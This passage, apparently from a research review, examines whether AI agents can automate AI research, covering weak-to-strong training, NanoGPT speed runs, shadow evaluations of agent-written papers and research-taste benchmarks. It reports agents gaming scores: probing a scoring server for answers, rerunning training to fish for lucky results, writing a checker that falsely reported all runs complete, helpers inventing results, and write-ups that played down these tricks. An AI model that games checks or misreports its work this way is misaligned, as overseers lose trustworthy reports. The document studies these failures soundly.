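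A bigger problem with the comparison is that the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and it scored 0.68. A person could try that in a day, since each training run took less than two hours. So 0.23 probably understates what two good researchers could do in a week if they were looking for new ideas. One of the less obvious methods kept only the examples where the teacher's mark fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples, and it scored 0.75. Many of the directions that worked were ones the authors had expected to fail.

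### Gaming the score

Wen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating. On a second task, which involved checking answers to mathematical problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let it bypass both the teacher and the student. On a third task, which involved checking computer code, agents simply ran the code. Agents also worked out how to extract correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. They trained many students that differed only in their random settings, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

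The researchers used chatbot replies for the main experiment because that task was the hardest to game, but the agents could still fit their methods to its test questions. As a fairer test, the researchers tried two of the methods on the maths and coding tasks. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on maths.

They then used Anthropic's production training system to try a method that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspected their own approach was to blame, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the large model's own judgments. They did not report trying the 0.97 method at that scale. The agents' best idea seems to work on more than one test, but there is no evidence yet that it would improve a model people use.

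### From RE-Bench to a 52-fold speed-up

RE-Bench (2024), an earlier baseline for such contests, was designed to compare agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. METR notes that the agents did better than people under short time limits and worse under long ones. In METR's apple-picking model of this pattern, an agent quickly collects the improvements within its reach, and running it for longer or a second time mostly turns up the same ones. People start more slowly but can reach harder ones.

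Scores have since risen substantially. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

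The figure of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is more informative. The human figure covers at most a day's work, and the same person might get much further in a month.

### The NanoGPT speed runs

The NanoGPT speed runs are a harder test because people have already optimised the starting code. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an analysis published in April, METR (2026) broke down a 31-fold speed-up by the origin of the ideas. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas a further 3.0 times, and invented ideas a further 1.6 times. Four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person,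 but the agents' contributions were relatively shallow.

In July METR had six models try to beat a record time of about 86 seconds, working alone with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. It wanted to measure each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people would achieve more for the same money. METR estimated that human progress costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge's estimates. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, and two older models made no improvement.

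These estimates are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also ran too many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR doubted that a more economical set-up would find much larger gains. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. The maintainer rejected some changes as brittle, including one that stopped training as soon as the score reached the target.

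A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Competitors can change little except the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model after each step. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Opus and GPT-5.5 had used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time over two weeks. Staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents could read the latest human entries and built heavily on them. When the company allowed only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

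By August the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a stricter test of 18 models that month, in which the agents had no internet access and so couldn't copy human entries. They started from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. The company usually ran at least three attempts per model and continued only the most promising, so these are best-case results.

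Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but the best ones did better by experimenting more carefully. They repeated borderline results, returned to ideas that had failed under earlier settings, and tried pairs of changes that hurt results separately but helped together. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run, sometimes because of their own bugs. No model invented a fundamentally new method, and the parts of the winning solutions all resembled published ones. A forum post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, found a similar gap between models in a contest to train an image classifier. Fable improved on the leading solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an older one and mostly adjusted the training length.

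### The human competition

The human side of these comparisons varied a great deal:

| Test | People | AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Two of the authors, seven days, existing methods | Nine agents, 800 hours in total | AI 0.97, people 0.23 |
| Anthropic's training code | A skilled researcher, four to eight hours | Claude Mythos Preview | AI 52×, person 4× |
| NanoGPT by time | Contest entrants, at an estimated $2,500 per 1% | Opus 4.8, up to $10,000 | AI 1.5%, people about 4% for the same money |
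| NanoGPT by steps, no internet | The contest's best entry | Fable 5, almost nine days | AI 82% of the way to the human record |

AI easily beats one or two people who have a day or a week, but falls short of a whole community's best work. Nothing published about the first two tests suggests that the people in them were elite researchers. The NanoGPT entrants have a better claim to being elite, since their contest produced Muon, an optimiser that other AI developers have widely adopted. METR found that ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speed-up.

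However, contributors to the NanoGPT record spent months building on each other's entries, sometimes with help from AI. One estimated that they had spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and conversation. An elite researcher who started from 3,290 steps, alone and without the internet, might not reach 2,600 in nine days either. None of these tests included that comparison, so they cannot show whether Fable 5 is better or worse at this work than the best individual. The agents did have more computing power. METR gave each agent 32 chips, while the two contributors it interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of the two said that the bottleneck was ideas.

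Testing AI alone may also understate its usefulness, since researchers normally work with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

### Choosing the score

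People chose the score in every one of these tests. In the weak-to-strong experiment, choosing it was a large part of the research. The worry is about models whose answers nobody can check, but the performance gap recovered can't be calculated without correct answers. In 2023, Burns and colleagues dealt with this by using a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor, on tasks where people already knew the answers. By the time the agents began, people had turned a vague worry about the future into an experiment that takes a few hours.

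Wen and colleagues argue that research taste may matter less than people think. If taste only means picking directions that turn out to work, trying many directions might do just as well. But the agents needed people to give them different directions, and trying everything is practical only when each attempt is cheap. METR points out that it may take millions of dollars of computing to learn whether a new training method helps at the scale of the largest models.

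Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object that improving a fixed score does not test whether an agent can decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that it should start again. Originality seems difficult for agents even with a fixed score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The comparison is harsh because the paper described a success, and most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too.

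Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which agents already do well. The NanoGPT record partly supports this, since imported and adapted ideas produced most of the speed-up. But somebody had to invent those ideas elsewhere, and easy imports became scarcer. METR estimates that in the later part of the contest, an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a copied one.

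## Open-ended research papers judged by their original authors

No program can reliably score an open-ended research paper, so the best judges are people who know the subject. Developers first relied on the anonymous reviewers used by academic conferences. In 2026 a group led from Princeton University instead used scientists who were better informed because they had spent months on the same questions.

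### The AI Scientist

The best-known system for automating a whole paper is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it comes up with an idea, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. The 2024 version started from code templates, but the 2025 version doesn't use them. It uses a tree search, trying several variants of an experiment and building on the most promising.

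In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference. One scored above the workshop's threshold for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes this as the first time a paper written entirely by AI had passed formal peer review. But workshops are side meetings, often for preliminary work, and they usually accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference. Also in 2025, a system called Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

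### Peer review as a yardstick

Passing peer review is weak evidence of quality, even for human authors. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested its own process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only 12 or 13 of those, about 25 papers get conflicting decisions.

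Because acceptance is so random, submitting more papers makes it more likely that a weak one will be accepted, and an AI system can write more papers with little effort. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. Sakana reported all three of its submissions, but other developers could publicise only their acceptances.

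Automated reviewers do not solve this problem yet. Lu and colleagues built one that predicts whether a conference would accept a paper, and they report a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject, so tossing a coin would score 50%. If both shares were 69% and a conference accepted 25 papers out of 100, the automated reviewer would approve about 17 of those 25 and about 23 of the other 75, so most of its approvals would be papers that the conference had rejected. Some of these errors come from randomness in the conference's decisions, which even a perfect judge of quality could not predict.

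### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed their "shadow evaluation" to avoid these problems. They give an AI agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the judges know the question extremely well. The test also resembles how many forecasters expect AI to speed up research, with scientists handing whole projects to agents and judging the results.

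The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper, by David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute and others, is about the stable patterns of behaviour that language models show. The agent had to find out whether one can break these "personas" into separate traits, and then measure and control them by changing the model's parameters.
- The TabPFN paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate, without any warning, when new data differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but ignore harmless changes in the data.

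The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools and start helper agents. Each agent had $3,000 of credits for the model, further credits for graphics chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could request reviews from a helper agent that was given only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

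The agents originally had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated a "weak reject", along with plans for further work, so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research itself.

### Two rejections

Both papers were clear rejections:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
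|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent looked for warning signs inside the model, found that the few it tried did not work, and concluded that none would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm, but Nguyen thought it was either an existing method or part of one. Africa found the Personas agent's choice of experiments "bizarre" and its prose so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

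The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found and fixed the problem. Before the runs, the researchers asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but none did. The collaborators' predictions about the quality of the papers were closer. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would rate one at least a weak accept.

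The original authors also saw some promise in the research. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also produced one result that Africa considered significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training a model only on the *style* of such answers did not have this effect.

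### Five failure modes

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

1. Poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list. It had trained the model on text typical of each trait, so the measure was partly circular.
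2. Uncreative responses to criticism. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each ended in a weak reject. It mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims.
3. Failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and settled on a negative result. It never changed course, although more than 100 hours remained.
4. Poor awareness of time and money. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
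5. Drifting away from instructions. Each agent had a paid credit for the best of the outside reviewing tools, and only one used it.

The agents thus gave up on ambitious ideas too quickly and kept working on weak ones for too long. They could have started over with helper agents that had no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. The paper's co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to stick to early conclusions.

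The agents' own reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but they listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also trusted the Stanford Agentic Reviewer too much. It was the most lenient of the outside tools and recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on that tool alone.

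AI may be better at criticising research than at producing it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) supports this view with a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed each other's work over twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. The shadow evaluations are weaker evidence because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

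### A second model

OpenClaw had crashed repeatedly, so a bad result might have been due to the software around the model. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with the same time and money, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent it back for more work.

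This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset that had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no new contribution. Since two models in two different set-ups failed in similar ways, OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

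### Weighing the verdict

Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges were not neutral. They knew AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. Africa also commented that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review.

Bias probably does not explain the rejections, though, because exceeding the page limit and overclaiming from a few failed experiments are faults whatever method a reviewer prefers. Nguyen agreed with some of the TabPFN agent's findings, since he knew from experience that the signals it had tested did not work. He also praised the paper's honest account of its limitations.

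In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for their view that runaway AI progress is unlikely to happen soon. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and they released both experts' reviews so that others could check their interpretation. However, they held back the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original paper was not yet public.

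A bigger gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it. The original authors took months and used far more computing power, and even an elite researcher might not produce a good conference paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the Opus agents did not use the resources they had, and that the reviewers complained mainly about the choice of experiments rather than their number. An extra month would therefore probably not have fixed these papers. But we still don't know how the agents compare with a good graduate student working to the same deadline.

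Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test in the natural sciences at about the same time (*Real science is harder than benchmarks*, 2026). Experts compared papers by specialised AI systems with published originals. The experts had not written the originals, which removes one source of bias, but the systems might have seen the originals in training or online.

### Newer models

Opus 4.8 is no longer one of the best models. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but apparently had not published results by early December 2026. Other groups have tested newer models in different ways.

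The largest of these tests is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. About half the projects were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, with internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

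The standard was strict, since one missing file was enough to fail a paper. The share of conditions that each model met is more informative:

| Model | Research conditions met | Honesty conditions met | Papers that met every honesty condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 89% | 6 of 15 |
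| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 98% | 11 of 15 |

GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the scientists' criteria for success on four of the 15 projects, and Opus 4.8 did so on none. Newer models are therefore getting closer to meeting these criteria. However, GPT-6 Astra graded the papers instead of the scientists, and it may have favoured its own work.

Some of the old failures remain. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked the results against the schedule instead of the plan, and the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

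The poor honesty scores seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Opus 4.8 reported its failures openly, but the two teams defined honesty differently. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between its text and its code, even a careless one, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to hide or misrepresent results. The main agent used by Kirgis and colleagues was also instructed to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported a result.

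Owen and Bye did find inflated results when they asked agents to invent a training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Both models recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores, but it is unclear whether they meant to cheat or were confused. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still failed to match its results. Even with the right idea, they struggled to carry it out.

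Results for Fable 5 may understate what Anthropic has internally, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### From a publishable paper to a field-changing one

The NeurIPS scoring scale gives a rough idea of how far these papers are from elite research. A score of 4 is a borderline accept, 5 is for work with a high impact on part of a field, and 6 is for papers that could reshape a whole area, the kind of work elite researchers are known for. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, which puts them two and three points below a borderline accept and four and five points below a 6.

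Even a 6 is only a prediction of how much a paper will matter. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence found that reviewers' scores for accepted papers had no correlation with later citations. Reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones. A future AI paper that passes review at NeurIPS would therefore show only that AI can do competent work, since the conference accepts thousands of papers a year and few of them change what the field believes.

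People had also chosen the research questions in the shadow evaluations and in *Into the Unknown*, and that choice is often the most important decision in a project. There are signs that AI is still weak at making it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

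AI could still speed up AI research without writing good papers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says its agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in making models more efficient, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress. Their experiment did not test that prediction, and they and their co-authors say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research.

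## Tests of research judgment

People chose the questions behind the major proofs of 2026, the NanoGPT contests and the shadow evaluations. Testing whether AI could choose as well as people do requires a way to tell good choices from bad ones. Testers have asked experts, run the experiments, counted citations and looked back at real projects to see where they went wrong. The results differ, partly because each method rewards something slightly different.

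### Asking experts

Experts disagree about research ideas too often for their raw opinions to be a reliable answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton ran into this problem when they built a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research (*TASTE*, 2026). They started with 93 proposals by full-time researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had not thought of.

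This produced 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Discussion by itself did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% for judgments in which a researcher still reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues always compared a researcher with the two who had taken part in the *other* discussion, so the increase cannot come from one person persuading another. To reach 68%, they had to discard more than four-fifths of the judgments.

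Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and only an experiment could settle that. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and such disagreements may have no right answer.

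For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the answer key 77% of the time, which is the paper's estimate of expert accuracy.

That figure measures agreement, which is not the same as being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that any researcher spots it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

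*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77

This gives a *q* of about 0.87. Under these assumptions, even a perfect judge would match the answer key only 87% of the time, because the key would be wrong 13% of the time. A brilliant researcher with unpopular views might score worse than an average one.

### How models scored on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Every model except Fable 5 fell within that range, and Fable 5 was only just above it. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring above the range would still have been nearly 40%.

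There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test, in which models scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions. However, both versions use the same small set of proposals, so the two results are weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be.

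One of the models' two main biases was sensitivity to the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to have the lowest scores.

The other bias came from following instructions too closely. Models gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question neatly, although the scoring guide told them not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, this was the main reason in 42% of the models' explanations. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but on only 18 pairs, or about three more correct answers. Doing exactly what the user asked is useful in an assistant, but researchers sometimes have to recognize that a question is a bad one.

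Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The low scores may partly reflect how the test was made. Opus 4.6 put the proposals through several rounds of selection before any of the ten researchers saw them. The researchers therefore saw only proposals that a Claude model had rated highly, and the remaining differences may have been the kind that such models are worst at detecting. Models would probably score higher on a test that mixed good proposals with obviously bad ones, but that test would be less like the choices researchers face.

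All ten researchers behind the 77% came from a fellowship programme or a single research centre, and even the most experienced had spent only four years in the field. A model that reached 77% would have matched the judgment of competent early-career researchers rather than elite ones.

### Running the experiments

Research ideas that look good on paper often fail in practice. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write ideas and to review a mix of human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones. Many people took this as a sign that AI could already match human researchers at coming up with ideas.

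*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a 2025 follow-up by the same team, randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper, which reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. After execution, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, eliminating the model's earlier advantage. On many measures, the human ideas scored higher.

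These models are now long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They are more useful for working out how to measure taste. If reviewers can prefer the weaker set of ideas until somebody tries them, then tests that judge only the proposal, as TASTE does, may give high scores to ideas that merely sound good.

In another 2025 study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had performed better on standard tests. Ordinary models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, was right 77% of the time. On pairs from language technology, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

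This is the best evidence that training can improve some part of research taste. But since the experts did no better than chance, the comparison does not show that the system had reached the level of a skilled researcher at work. Researchers rarely have to guess from a short description, because they can run a small trial, ask a colleague or wait for more evidence. The pairs also came with a fixed measure of success, so the system never had to decide whether either method was worth having.

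### Counting citations

TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and two colleagues released as an early result in 2025, tried to test the choice of research direction without using expert judges. It distinguishes *strategic* taste (choosing which direction to pursue) from *tactical* taste (choosing how to pursue it). The team collected papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models, narrowed them down to 38, and ranked these by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. They then showed models the core ideas of two papers at a time, asked them to choose one, and combined the choices into a second ranking.

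Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the citation ranking, even though the papers were more than a year old when these models came out and might have been in their training data. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the whole introduction and methods section of each paper, the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking rose to about 0.5. However, those sections often discuss how the experiments turned out.

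No people took the test, so we can't tell whether a good researcher would have done better. Sinatra and colleagues found that citations depend heavily on luck and fame, and a one-paragraph summary leaves out the author, the timing and the quality of the work. A low score may therefore mean only that the task is close to impossible.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Day-to-day research consists largely of small decisions about what to do next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using records of its own researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour that wasted time before the session got back on track. It showed a model everything up to that moment and asked what it would do next.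 Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

Claude preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, at 51% of the 129 moments. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it preferred the model's suggestion at 64%, or about 17 more moments.

The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview had better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because it includes only moments when the researcher is known to have chosen badly. A model with worse judgment overall could still often improve on those choices. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

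A footnote gives the other half of the picture. On 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, Claude judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Suppose that both percentages apply to the same model, and that researchers take a detour at one decision in ten and choose well at the other nine. The model would then win overall in

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

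of decisions. For it to win more than half, over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours. This is only a rough calculation, because real decisions also include many that are neither strong nor bad. But it suggests that in early 2026 the researchers' judgment was still clearly better overall. A researcher who wanted to benefit from the model's advice would need to know when to take it, and knowing that also requires taste.

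Another weakness is that the judge, Claude, may favor suggestions that resemble its own writing or reasoning, and a longer or more careful suggestion may look better than a researcher's terse instruction. The 20% result rules out a judge that always sides with the model, but a smaller bias is still possible. The judge also had information that the researcher's step had led nowhere, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led nowhere too.

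The improvement from 51% to 64% is harder to dismiss, because every model was tested on the same moments. A bias towards models in general would affect both figures. The increase could still be misleading if newer models write more persuasive suggestions but not better ones. Only human judges or real follow-up experiments could rule that out.

### METR's November update

In METR's latest measurements, AI performs differently on work with a checkable answer than on work without one. Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

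The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent growth in time horizons is thus more impressive than the same proportional growth a few years earlier.

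But the 27-hour figure applies to only one family of tasks. In January, METR (2026) noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good test of taste because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what would count as evidence, and the judges might use the result. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

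However, the designs were improving. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably pass that bar without being useful to METR. Apparently, a model can produce a respectable design that no expert would choose to run. The shadow evaluations had a similar result, with reasonable first hypotheses but not reasonable papers.

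In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already included a set of conceptual arguments with expert ratings in its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Such arguments have no known right answer, so a low score on this kind of test, as on TASTE, could mean poor reasoning or merely unusual opinions.

METR's reports on individual models show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By September, an early version of Mythos 5.2 did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. METR (2026) was uncertain, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

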